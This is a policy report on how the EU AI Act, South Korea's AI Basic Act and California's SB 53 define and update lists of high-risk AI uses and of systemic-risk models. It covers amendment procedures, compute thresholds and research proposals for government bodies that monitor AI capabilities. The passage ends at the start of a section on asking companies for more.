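# How Governments Can Measure and Forecast AI Capabilities to Update Risk-Based Regulatory Lists

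## Risk-based lists and why they go out of date

A risk-based list is a legal list of AI uses or models that are banned or subject to duties. Legislators use lists because the term "AI" is too broad to regulate on its own, covering both programs that play games and programs that diagnose eye disease. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, argued that any rule based on the term alone will apply to many systems that don't need regulating. A list limits regulation to areas where lawmakers expect harm. But it reflects their judgement, at the time of drafting, about what AI systems can do and how people use them, and both soon change.

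The fullest example is the European Union's AI Act, which the EU published in July 2024 and amended in 2026. It sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The top level consists of banned practices, and the *AI Act* overview from the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, lists nine. One is emotion recognition at work, so an employer may not use software that reads the moods of staff from their faces, except for medical or safety reasons. The second level covers high-risk systems, such as software that sorts CVs for a recruiter. Providers may sell these systems only after showing that they meet requirements including risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. The third level mainly requires openness. For example, the company behind a chatbot has to let people know that they are talking to a machine. All other systems are minimal risk and carry no new duties. This level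 includes most AI systems, according to the Commission's questions and answers on the Act. The face check that unlocks a phone is one example.

According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* note, the duties for listed high-risk uses start on 2 December 2027, so nobody has yet seen how they work in practice.

### Listing uses and classifying models

The Act's high-risk list, Annex III, has 25 entries, called use cases, in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, qualifies as high-risk separately, through Annex I. A typical Annex III entry, the first under employment, covers AI systems that providers intend for recruiting or selecting people, and lists three tasks: targeting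 job adverts, filtering applications and evaluating candidates (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Annex III*).

Whether an AI system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, not its code. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* explains this purpose as the use the provider has in mind, including its context and conditions, as described in the provider's documentation. A program that ranks people by scoring their past behaviour is high-risk if the maker sells it to recruiters for ranking applicants. The same program sold to a games company for matching players of similar skill is not listed in Annex III and carries none of the duties for high-risk systems. The rules for face recognition vary even more by use. Unlocking a phone brings no new duties, picking a face out of a crowd is high-risk, and live use by police in public places is banned,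 with narrow exceptions.

The Act treats AI models differently from AI systems. A model is the component inside the product. For example, ChatGPT is a system, and GPT-3.5 was the model that first powered it. A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and developers can build it into many products, so it has no single use to look up in an annex. The Act instead sorts these models by capability and sets extra duties for the strongest, known as systemic-risk models. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* text, a model falls into this group if it has "high impact capabilities", which assessors judge with technical tools including benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities once its developer has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer,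 to train it.

*Recital 111*, part of the Act's preamble as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard is relative, so it rises automatically whenever somebody releases a better model, but the 10^25 figure stays the same until the Commission changes it.

Each method has a known weakness. Schuett tested them against six requirements for a legal definition, including precision and flexibility. Schuett found definitions by application precise and easy to apply, but considered their flexibility debatable because new applications will almost certainly emerge. Definitions by capability cope better with technical progress but cover too much. For example, an industrial robot and a vending machine can both manipulate physical objects, but they pose very different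 risks. Schuett recommended combining the methods and, in a revision written after the Commission's 2021 proposal, suggested that the Commission also define capabilities. The final Act uses both methods, but mostly separately. Annex III entries set no minimum level of capability, and the presumption in Article 51 does not consider how the model is used.

### How a list goes wrong

Lawyers call a definition under-inclusive when it leaves out cases that need regulation and over-inclusive when it covers cases that do not. A list that largely avoided both problems when it was adopted can develop either one over time.

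Missing uses are the easier error to find because someone is usually complaining about them. Apps that make fake nude pictures of real people are the clearest case so far. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*, reported that the European Commission had told a member of the European Parliament in a letter that the existing bans did not cover sexual deepfakes. Legislators added a ninth ban in the 2026 amendment, and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026. Self-help therapy chatbots are a less clear case. In its first yearly review of the lists, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the Commission concluded that most of these chatbots fit no entry in Annex III and chose to keep watching them before considering an amendment. Smith (2026), in *The Commission reviewed its AI list*, thought this was the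 most revealing part of the review, given that such products have caused documented deaths in Europe.

The opposite error, which attracts less attention, is to keep a use on the list after the technology, or the practice around it, has made it safe. Companies then keep paying for compliance that protects nobody. The Act partly addresses this with a filter in the European Commission's *Article 6* text. A system in a listed use is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does only a narrow procedural task or improves work that a human has already finished. A program that only converts job applications into one file format would probably qualify. The filter never applies to systems that profile people. It also exempts only individual systems, so somebody still has to delete an entry that has become harmless as a whole, and the first review led to no deletions.

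A list can also go out of date when a model can do something the drafters did not plan for, and the Act's own history is the best example. The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 had no specific provisions on general-purpose AI, as Madiega (2023) recorded in *General-purpose artificial intelligence* for the European Parliament's research service. The Council, which represents the member governments, published a compromise text in November 2021, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2021). It added insurance and pollution control to the draft high-risk list, removed crime analytics, and introduced an article on general-purpose systems. Under that article, putting such a system on the market should trigger none of the requirements, because the system had no intended purpose in the legal sense. This was logical in a scheme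 built on intended purpose, but it left a large gap. Madiega relays warnings from scientists that the law would cover particular applications and miss the models underneath.

A year later, on 6 December 2022, the Council of the European Union reversed its stance and adopted a negotiating position with specific rules for general-purpose systems that might be used in high-risk ways. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier, and by January 2023 it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Its popularity surprised EU legislators, according to Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*. Parliament responded in June 2023 by proposing duties for the underlying models.

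The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a draft dated 28 November 2023, merged the two approaches. It treated training compute above 10^26 operations as a sign of high capability and 10,000 registered business users in the EU as a sign of reach. It also required the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date. Negotiators reached a political deal on 8 December after a 36-hour session. The final Act sets the compute figure at 10^25, a tenth of the draft's, which suggests that neither number had a very firm basis.

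ChatGPT's abilities were not entirely new. OpenAI had released GPT-3, which could already translate, summarise and answer questions, in 2020, the year before the proposal. The change in the winter of 2022 was partly in the model but mostly in the number of people using it.

### From capability to harm

Capability is what an AI system can do when somebody sets it up and prompts it properly, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Before it hurts anyone, more has to happen. Somebody has to put it to the use in question, people have to come within reach of the results, and that exposure has to end in an injury or a loss that no safeguard prevents. As a rough sketch:

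$$\text{expected harm} \approx P(\text{use} \mid \text{capability}) \times N_{\text{exposed}} \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{exposure}) \times \text{severity}$$

The second factor alone can outweigh all the others. The European Commission gives the example of a face-recognition system with an error rate of 0.1%. Suppose that it wrongly flags one face in a thousand. At the door of an office where 50 people arrive each day, it would raise a false alarm about once every 20 days. In a station with 100,000 passengers a day, the same software with the same test score would raise 100 false alarms daily, and the police may stop an innocent person each time.

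An AI system can also be dangerous because it is not capable enough. Schuett gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that cannot reliably identify pedestrians. Much of Annex III is about this kind of failure, such as a hiring tool that rejects good applicants or a credit score that is wrong. With systemic-risk models, the worry is mostly that they are capable enough to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. So the same jump in test scores could be an argument both for taking a use off Annex III and for putting a model under extra duties.

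Regulators classify by capability mostly because they can measure it before release, while use and harm show up afterwards. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on AI and cyber defence, says a proper assessment of a cyber threat would need to cover how easily and cheaply people can adopt the capability, how the resources of attackers and defenders compare, and how large the damage could be. Because that assessment is so hard to do, the report recommends using capability level as a stand-in. The 10^25 rule in turn uses computing power as a stand-in for capability.

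Some researchers are trying to model the steps between an AI capability and the harm it could cause. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks a plausible path to harm into measurable steps and puts a number on each, because capability tests alone often miss how attackers behave, whom they target and how the harm arrives. These numbers are the weak point of the approach. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no consensus on the state of the art. Nuclear safety methods assume that engineers can list the ways a plant might fail, but nobody can do that for a general-purpose system in an open-ended setting. The steps also depend on one another. The later stages of a cyberattack happen only if the earlier ones succeed, so a model that treats them as independent will miscalculate the total risk.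 The paper covers only catastrophic misuse and some forms of loss of control, not algorithmic bias, so it is much more useful for systemic-risk models than for hiring software.

### The evidence a regulator needs

To keep a list current, a government has to measure what AI systems can do, forecast what they will be able to do, observe how people use them and what harm follows, decide whether the evidence justifies a change, and then amend the list.

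The most common measuring tool is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Because the tasks stay the same, anyone can compare two models, or this year's model with last year's. A capability evaluation is any structured test of what a system can do, including benchmarks, probing by experts and trials with human users. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends that such evaluations cover sustained planning, tool use, work under reduced supervision and performance in unfamiliar conditions, and that they take into account the tools and permissions the system has in practice. A gain that looks modest on a general benchmark can matter a lot in a particular setting.

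A capability forecast states how likely AI systems are to reach a specific capability by a specific date, in terms that can be checked later, such as "a 60% chance that some system passes this set of tasks by the end of 2027." "AI will soon transform recruitment" doesn't qualify because nobody could show it to be wrong. Regulators need forecasts because laws take years to pass and take effect. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to publication, and the duties for Annex III uses will start more than six and a half years after the proposal.

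An incident database collects reported cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. It provides evidence about real-world harm that capability tests cannot. The European Commission relied mainly on the database run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. That database draws mostly on media coverage, so it is unlikely to include harms that journalists did not report.

The last two steps are legal procedures. The Commission can change Annex III by a delegated act, which is a rule it adopts under powers in the AI Act and which Parliament or the Council can block. Changing the bans requires new legislation. Someone has to repeat the earlier steps, so since 2021 researchers have proposed a standing public body for this work. A single round of testing goes out of date quickly. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, a system may acquire new tools or responsibilities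 after its first evaluation, which makes the earlier findings incomplete even if the model has not changed.

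## How the law allows a list to be changed

Most changes to the AI Act need a new law, which the European Parliament and the Council have to agree on. The European Commission can change some parts itself by delegated act, such as the uses in Annex III and the compute threshold for models (European Commission, 2025).

The 2026 amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, barely changed these procedures. The operative text in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, changes Article 5 on bans, Article 6 on classification, Article 97 on delegated acts and Article 113 on dates. It does not change Articles 7, 51, 52, 90 and 112 or Annexes III and XIII. The main change for Annex III is that duties for listed uses will start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of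 the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attribute the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

### Adding a use

Article 7 sets two conditions, both required, for adding or modifying a use case in Annex III. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 7*, providers must intend the systems for use in one of the eight existing areas, and the systems must pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least equal to that of systems already on the list.

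The first condition limits additions to the eight areas in Annex III. The essential services area already includes AI that prices life and health insurance, and extending that entry to car insurance would probably meet this condition. A companion chatbot for lonely adults belongs to none of the eight areas, so the Commission could not add it by delegated act, however dangerous it turned out to be.

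The second condition compares the risk of a new use with the risk of uses already listed. In its first annual review, the European Commission interpreted this as requiring a "demonstrable and comparable risk", and wrote that technological novelty or public concern would not be enough. But Article 7 doesn't specify which listed use to compare with, and Annex III ranges from software that monitors students for cheating in exams to software that helps officials decide asylum claims. A new use would be much easier to add if it only had to match the least risky entry rather than a typical one.

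To judge the risk, the Commission must take eleven criteria into account:

- what the provider intends the system to do
- how widely people use it, or are likely to
- what data it processes and how much, especially sensitive data such as health records
- how far it acts on its own, and whether a human can override a decision that may lead to harm
- whether it has already caused harm or significant concern, as shown for example by reports or documented allegations to national authorities
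- how severe the harm could be, how many people it could affect, and whether it would fall mainly on one group
- how far people depend on the result, particularly if they cannot reasonably opt out
- whether those people are in a weak position compared with the organisation using the system, for instance because of their age, knowledge or finances
- how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome
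- how large and how likely the benefits are, including safer products
- how far existing EU law already prevents the risk or gives people a remedy, leaving aside claims for damages

Car insurance shows how these criteria can conflict. Drivers must have it by law, so they cannot opt out, and pricing software may use detailed data on where and how they drive. Both facts favour listing the software. But a driver who gets a bad quote can try another insurer, and insurance and data protection law already apply. The Act gives the criteria no weights, and the Commission claims "a certain margin of discretion" in applying them, so two careful officials could reach opposite answers from the same evidence.

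Under Article 7, harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. Only those harms can put a use on the list, so the reversibility criterion will nearly always weigh in favour of listing.

None of the eleven criteria mentions what a system is capable of, though the one on autonomy comes closest. A better test score therefore counts only if someone can connect it to one of the criteria, for example by showing that more people will now use the system or that its errors will do less damage. The criteria allow forecasts because they cover likely use and potential harm as well as past harm.

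### Removing a use

A use can be removed from the list only if it no longer poses any significant risk to fundamental rights, health or safety, judged by the same eleven criteria, and if removing it would not lower the overall level of protection under EU law.

The test for deleting a use is harder to satisfy than the test for adding one. Suppose a listed use becomes much safer, so that its risk is still significant but well below that of every other entry. The Commission could not delete it, even though the use would no longer be risky enough to add. Whether companies have to comply therefore depends on whether the use was listed before it became safer.

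The condition on overall protection may be even harder to meet. Deleting an entry ends duties such as human oversight and risk management for every system it covers. To show that protection stays the same, the Commission would have to argue that those duties had stopped protecting anyone, or that another EU law provides the same protection. In its review, the Commission described the first condition slightly more loosely, as a use that no longer poses "a high risk of harm", but the wording in Article 7 is "any significant risks", and a court would apply that wording.

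### Changing what an entry covers

The Commission can also change the list's effect without adding or removing entries, by changing the filter in Article 6 that exempts harmless systems within a listed use. Under paragraphs 6 and 7, it may add or modify filter conditions by delegated act if it has "concrete and reliable evidence" that some systems in Annex III pose no significant risk. It must delete a condition if similar evidence shows that people need the protection. Changing the filter is more precise than removing an entry, because it can exempt the harmless systems and keep the rest. The 2026 amendment did not change these powers, but it added paragraphs to Article 6 that narrow the term "safety component". Software used solely for purposes such as convenience or quality control does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. This matters mostly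 for products under Annex I, but it also affects the critical infrastructure entry in Annex III, which covers AI systems intended as safety components.

Guidelines are a softer way to change which systems count as high-risk. Article 6 required the Commission to publish guidelines on high-risk classification, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), from the compliance company Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission extended its consultation from 23 June to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year.

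The guidelines are not binding. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledges in its general part that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. National authorities will still start from the guidelines, and Secure Privacy advises any company that classifies its product differently to keep a written record of its reasons. The Commission can update the examples in the guidelines, and neither Parliament nor the Council gets a formal period to object. An example that brings a type of product into an existing entry could therefore have much the same effect as a small amendment, with far less procedure. However, an example cannot extend an entry beyond its wording, and a company that disagrees can go to court.

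### How a delegated act works

The Commission drafts the act. The European Commission's *Article 97* text requires it to consult experts chosen by each member state before adoption. After adopting the act, the Commission notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time, and they have three months to object. Either can extend this period by another three months. If both say early that they will not object, the act can enter into force sooner.

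If the Commission adopted an act on 1 March 2028, the act could be in force in early June, or in early September after an extension. Drafting has no deadline and could easily take longer than all the other steps combined.

Either Parliament or the Council can stop a delegated act by objecting to it. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which governs delegated acts across EU law, an objection requires a majority of all members in Parliament or a qualified majority of governments in the Council. Neither can amend the text, so if Parliament likes a new entry but thinks it is too broad, it has to block the whole act and hope for a better draft.

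The power to adopt these acts lasts five years from 1 August 2024, then renews automatically for five more unless Parliament or the Council opposes the extension at least three months before the end. The Commission has to report on the delegation nine months before the end, around the start of November 2028. Either institution can also revoke the power at any time, but acts already in force would stay in force.

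Article 97 has given the Commission the power to amend the list since August 2024. But under the 2026 dates, Article 7, which contains the tests for amending it, is in a part of the Act that applies to Annex III only from 2 December 2027. It is unclear whether the Commission could lawfully amend the list before then. In its review, the Commission wrote that the monitoring and revision of the Act apply even before the high-risk rules do, and it used the Article 7 tests to assess the list. If a court ruled that the Commission had to wait, it could use the power for only about 20 months of the first five-year term.

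A change to the list would also not reach every product at once. Under the amended Article 111, high-risk systems already on the market before 2 December 2027 come under the Act only if their makers later change the design significantly. The main exception is systems meant for public authorities, whose providers and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply. These provisions deal with the original start date, so if a use joined the list in 2029, for example, the delegated act would need to set how long companies have to prepare.

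### What needs a new law

The Treaty lets lawmakers delegate only the "non-essential elements" of a law. The Commission's delegated powers do not cover the eight area headings of Annex III or the bans in Article 5, so changing either requires a Commission proposal and agreement between Parliament and the Council.

The Act contains no test for new bans, so the Commission had to work one out from the purpose of the existing ones. In its first review, it looked for a new practice that undermines EU values or fundamental rights and that no current ban covers. There also had to be a gap that other EU laws did not fill. These working criteria do not bind Parliament or the Council.

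The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union have already added to the list of bans once. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025, mainly to delay and simplify duties, and Spain suggested adding a ban during the negotiations. In comments collected by the Council, Belgium supported the aim but did not want the idea to hold up the bill. The two institutions had a provisional agreement by 13 May 2026, and the Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records the vote on 16 June. The law took effect on 27 July, just over eight months after the proposal.

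Eight months is probably close to the fastest this route can go. The high-risk duties would have started on 2 August if the bill had failed, so everyone had a reason to hurry, and the ban was attached to a bill already in progress. The original AI Act took more than three years.

The annual review played little part in the amendment. The amending law's recitals mention the duty to keep Article 5 under review, but negotiators settled the text a week before the Commission adopted its first review on 20 May. The Official Journal gives the spread of "nudification" apps as the reason for urgency.

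The new text adds two points to Article 5, one on non-consensual realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person and the other on child sexual abuse material. The Commission counts them together as the ninth ban, while the compliance guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) counts ten bans in total.

Both points cover more than a system's intended purpose. A provider breaks the law by selling a system made to produce such material, or by selling a general image generator that lacks reasonable safeguards and whose design or capabilities make that output foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical changes. Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. This standard, which has no equivalent in Annex III, means the ban will adapt to some technical progress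 without an amendment. For example, a filter that was adequate in 2026 may fall short in 2029.

### The review calendar

The European Commission's *Article 112* text requires the Commission to assess once a year whether Annex III and the list of bans need changing, and to send its findings to Parliament and the Council. This duty lasts as long as the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts. If Parliament let that power lapse in 2029, the yearly reviews would end too, including those of the bans, even though the bans do not depend on that power.

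The reviews are meant to be yearly, but the first came out more than 21 months after the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

The Commission reviews the area headings on a slower cycle. It must report by 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, on whether to extend them or add new ones, so it left the question out of its 2026 review. A new area recommended in August 2028 would still need a proposal and a vote, and could hardly become law before 2029 unless the Commission started early, which it is free to do. Under *Article 112*, it must propose amendments "if necessary", taking account of technological developments and the effects of AI on health, safety and rights.

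A report on the Act as a whole is due by 2 August 2029 and every four years afterwards, and a report on enforcement is due by 2 August 2031. Both must consider whether the EU needs a separate agency to fix problems with enforcement, and may come with proposals for amendments.

The AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, must develop an "objective and participative methodology" for evaluating risk in these reviews. National authorities must give the Commission information when it asks. The method for the first review consisted of the legal criteria, consultations with governments and the public, and a search of incident databases.

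Article 112 does not require the Commission to amend Annex III, whatever the Commission finds. It contains no trigger, which is a result set in advance that obliges an authority to take a stated step. The Commission could report every year that a use is causing harm and still leave the list unchanged, and it would face only political pressure to act.

### The route for models

General-purpose models join the systemic-risk list one at a time, and most do so because of the compute used to train them. A common estimate for the kind of model behind a chatbot is

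$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and *D* the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens comes to about 1.02 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold. Developers choose both numbers before training, so they usually know in advance which side of the line a model will be on.

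Under the European Commission's *Article 52* text, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition for classifying a model as a systemic risk, or of learning that it will meet it. The deadline can therefore expire before the model exists. With the notification, the provider may argue that the model is an exception because its specific characteristics mean it presents no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and if the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays classified as a systemic risk.

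The Commission can also designate a model that is below the compute threshold. It must then consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in full. They cover:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time and energy use
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
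- benchmarks and evaluations of capability, including how many tasks the model can do without extra training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous it is and what tools it can use
- reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end users

Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment" of these criteria, so no single figure decides whether a model qualifies. A small, cheaply trained model could qualify because it works autonomously with powerful tools, and a fairly ordinary one could qualify because of its reach. Unlike the eleven criteria for Annex III, this list explicitly includes benchmarks, so the results of capability tests can count directly in the decision.

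The Act's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, can prompt a designation by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert". According to the European Commission's *Article 90* text, the panel needs reason to suspect either that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel must give its reasons in the alert, describe the facts and name a contact at the provider. After informing the AI Board, which represents the member states, the Commission can choose to use its powers to investigate. Since 2 August 2026 those powers have included requests for information, access to the model for testing, and fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover, according to the Commission's help pages for the Act.

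A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, and again six months after each refusal. The request must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. Article 52 offers this only for models designated under Annex XIII. If a model was classified through the compute presumption and its provider's initial challenge failed, the article provides no similar reassessment, although the provider could still go to court. This gap will matter more as models age. A model's training compute never goes down, but high-impact capabilities are relative to the most advanced models, so a model that was exceptional at release may be mediocre three years later.

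The Commission can change the general rules for models as well as individual classifications. Under Article 51, it "shall adopt" delegated acts to amend the thresholds, and to add benchmarks and indicators, when necessary to reflect the state of the art. For Annex III, it is only "empowered" to act. But the Article 51 duty has no timetable, because the yearly review in Article 112 covers only Annex III and the bans. The Commission can also update the criteria in Annex XIII by delegated act, and it must publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date.

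### South Korea and California

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, also regulates AI by area of use. It names ten areas, including energy, drinking water, health care, hiring and loan decisions, and the assessment of school pupils. An eleventh category covers any other area that a presidential decree specifies because of its significant effect on life, physical safety or fundamental rights. The Korean government can therefore add a whole new area by decree, which the EU can do only by legislation. It doesn't have to show that the risk matches that of the existing areas, and the National Assembly has no veto like the one in Article 97. The cabinet must discuss the decree, and ministries normally give the public at least 40 days to comment. Deleting one of the ten listed areas would still take an act of the Assembly.

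California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, regulates developers of "frontier models" instead of listing uses. It defines these models as those trained with more than 10^26 operations, and puts extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to update these definitions in light of technical developments, scientific literature and accepted standards. The legislature would have to pass a bill to change them.

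SB 53 is more specific than the EU AI Act about what makes a good threshold. The department has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the definition is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Training compute does better on all three than the "overall assessment" in Annex XIII, which may make the department slow to recommend a capability-based measure.

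| What changes | Who decides | Test | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III: add or modify a use | Commission; Parliament or Council can block | Within the eight areas; risk at least equal to that of listed uses | Usually 3 to 6 months after adoption, plus drafting |
| Annex III: remove a use | Same | No significant risk left; no loss of overall protection | Same |
| Filter conditions in Article 6 | Same | Concrete and reliable evidence | Same |
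| Annex III: new area heading | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | None in the Act | First review due by August 2028, then legislation |
| New ban | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | None in the Act | Just over 8 months from proposal to law in 2026 |
| Compute threshold and benchmarks for models | Commission; Parliament or Council can block | Necessary to reflect the state of the art | Usually 3 to 6 months after adoption, plus drafting |
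| Annex XIII criteria | Same | None beyond "specifying and updating" | Same |
| Designation of one model | Commission alone | Capabilities or impact equivalent to high-impact capabilities, judged by Annex XIII | No fixed period; provider can seek reassessment after 6 months |
| South Korea: new area | Government, by presidential decree | Significant effect on life, safety or fundamental rights | Normally at least 40 days for comment, plus drafting |
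| California: definitions of frontier models and developers | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | Advice must reflect technology, science and accepted standards | First advice due by 1 January 2027, then a bill |

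## Proposals for a standing public monitoring body

The AI Act requires the Commission to review its lists every year but does not require any public body to measure AI capabilities regularly between reviews. Researchers began proposing such a body, or parts of one, before the Act existed. Their proposals differ mainly in how much the body could learn from inside AI companies and whether anyone would have to act on its findings.

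### Advice to the Commission, 2020 and 2021

In February 2020 the European Commission published a white paper on regulating AI and asked for comments. In *Response to the European Commission's consultation on AI*, Belfield, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2020), a group of academics, most of them at Cambridge, supported its plan for a list of high-risk sectors and urged it to keep a clause on periodic review. They wanted most of the evidence to come from independent testing centres, which would check high-risk systems before sale. Developers would also record the computing power they used and any incidents, such as unexpected behaviour, and could share the incidents anonymously. The group also asked for clear benchmarks for vague legal terms. Without one, the maker of a hiring tool could call its training data "sufficiently representative" because it included some women, however few.

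The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Consultation on the European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a response from Oxford, discussed incidents in more detail. Companies might not report them for fear of bad publicity, so it suggested anonymity, legal requirements or payments for reports. Its model was the European Medicines Agency, which keeps a central store of the safety reports that drug companies file. The Oxford group also wanted risk assessments to count users, which matters for a list because an application can grow from hundreds of users to millions without any change in the software. Neither response asked for capability forecasts or a permanent observatory. However, the Oxford group wanted the Commission to work with other countries on testing methods, technical standards, research and a shared understanding of AI risks. It also suggested exploring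 a global incident database, like the one the International Atomic Energy Agency runs for nuclear plants.

After the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, several of the Cambridge authors wrote again. Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021), in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission’s Proposal for a Regulation*, worried that the Commission would have the power to amend the high-risk list and rarely use it. They pointed to arms control, where several regimes have struggled to update their lists of controlled goods in time. They recommended that:

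- the European AI Board could propose changes to the annexes, including the lists of restricted and high-risk systems
- the Commission would set dates for considering revisions
- some Board members would have expertise in monitoring, assessment and horizon scanning, which is the systematic search for early signs of change
- the EU would keep an anonymised incident database, built from the serious incidents that providers would have to report anyway
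- the Commission could add uses outside the eight areas of Annex III, and uses that harm society without clearly harming any one person.

This would shorten the path from evidence to amendment, because the body proposing amendments would include the people who track the technology.

The last and most far-reaching recommendation was to delete one point of Article 7, so that the Commission could list systems outside the law's eight areas. Clarke and colleagues gave the example of a digital assistant that offers people financial, legal or medical advice, which seemed to fit none of those areas. The therapy chatbots in the Commission's 2026 review raised a similar problem. The group thought the fix was easy, but it might have been harder, because a court could well decide that the choice of areas a law covers is too essential for lawmakers to delegate.

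### A measuring team inside government

Clarke and colleagues asked EU institutions and governments to fund more monitoring but did not say who would do it. Later the same month, one of those colleagues, Whittlestone, published *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) with Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. The paper proposed that governments track AI much as they track inflation or road traffic.

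They distinguished measurement from monitoring. Measurement means gathering information that reduces uncertainty about a question, such as whether face-recognition software works equally well for everyone. The 2018 Gender Shades project tested several commercial systems and found that they performed inconsistently across genders and skin types. IBM responded by updating its software. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested more than a hundred systems and also found large disparities.

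Monitoring means repeating measurements to detect changes. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to audit AI systems continuously rather than occasionally, because developers keep updating their systems after a test. A monitoring team could also compare trends. If it found that tools for attacking computer networks were improving faster than tools for defending them, a government could put more money into defence.

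The team would track AI systems already in use, including their biases, reliability and effects on society. It would also track new capabilities through research papers, benchmark results and inputs such as data and computing power. Inputs may give the earliest warning, since a developer has to gather chips and data before it has a model to test.

Whittlestone and Clark also suggested comparing related measures. ImageNet is a standard set of photographs for testing image recognition, and researchers have made harder versions that show the same objects in other forms, such as cartoons and sculptures. If scores rise on the photographs but not on the cartoons, the systems are becoming more accurate without becoming much more robust. An official deciding whether a use is safe enough to remove from Annex III would care more about the score on the cartoons.

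Civil servants would do the core work of setting the objectives and keeping the main datasets and search tools, while universities or companies could do specialised work under contract. Whittlestone and Clark expected this arrangement to produce results that fit policy needs and to build a group of technically skilled officials whom other departments could consult.

They advised starting with small pilots. One would record concrete cases of harm across a country, another would track which work tasks companies use AI for, and a third would examine whom AI datasets leave out. They said each pilot needed a policy problem and an official who wanted the answer, because they feared that a government might set up a "measurement body" with no connection to actual decisions. That could easily happen with Annex III, because the Article 7 criteria leave out capability, so a team that published only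 benchmark scores would give the Commission little it could use directly.

In a footnote, Whittlestone and Clark ruled out privileged access to companies. Governments would study what is commercially available, using only information an ordinary customer could get. They allowed one partial exception, in which companies might privately share information about emerging security threats. The limit made the plan cheap and easy for industry to accept, but it also meant the team could test a model only once it was on sale. Clark's own company is one that such a team would monitor.

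The paper ends by predicting three consequences of not monitoring AI. Companies would deploy harmful AI that governments had no tools to address. The information gap between companies and governments would widen, and unwelcome surprises would lead to hurried, badly informed laws. Finally, industry would pay for measurement schemes that served its own commercial interests.

The second prediction has held up best. ChatGPT appeared 15 months later, and EU legislators rewrote their draft in response. In March 2023 its developer, OpenAI, released GPT-4 without disclosing the model's size, training data or computing power. But a monitoring team's measurements alone would probably not have prevented the surprise, because legislators had already been warned and didn't act. Clarke and colleagues had named GPT-3 in their August 2021 submission and cautioned that it was unclear whether the maker of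 a general-purpose system or the company adapting it would have to meet the requirements. Three months later the Council proposed to exempt such systems.

Clark (2023) returned to the research-tracking half of the plan in a book chapter, *Information Markets and AI Development*, recommending that governments build infrastructure for monitoring AI publications and connect it to policymaking. Clark also described how AI researchers use shared metrics to regulate themselves informally, and warned that benchmarks were becoming irrelevant at an increasing rate.

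### Asking companies for more

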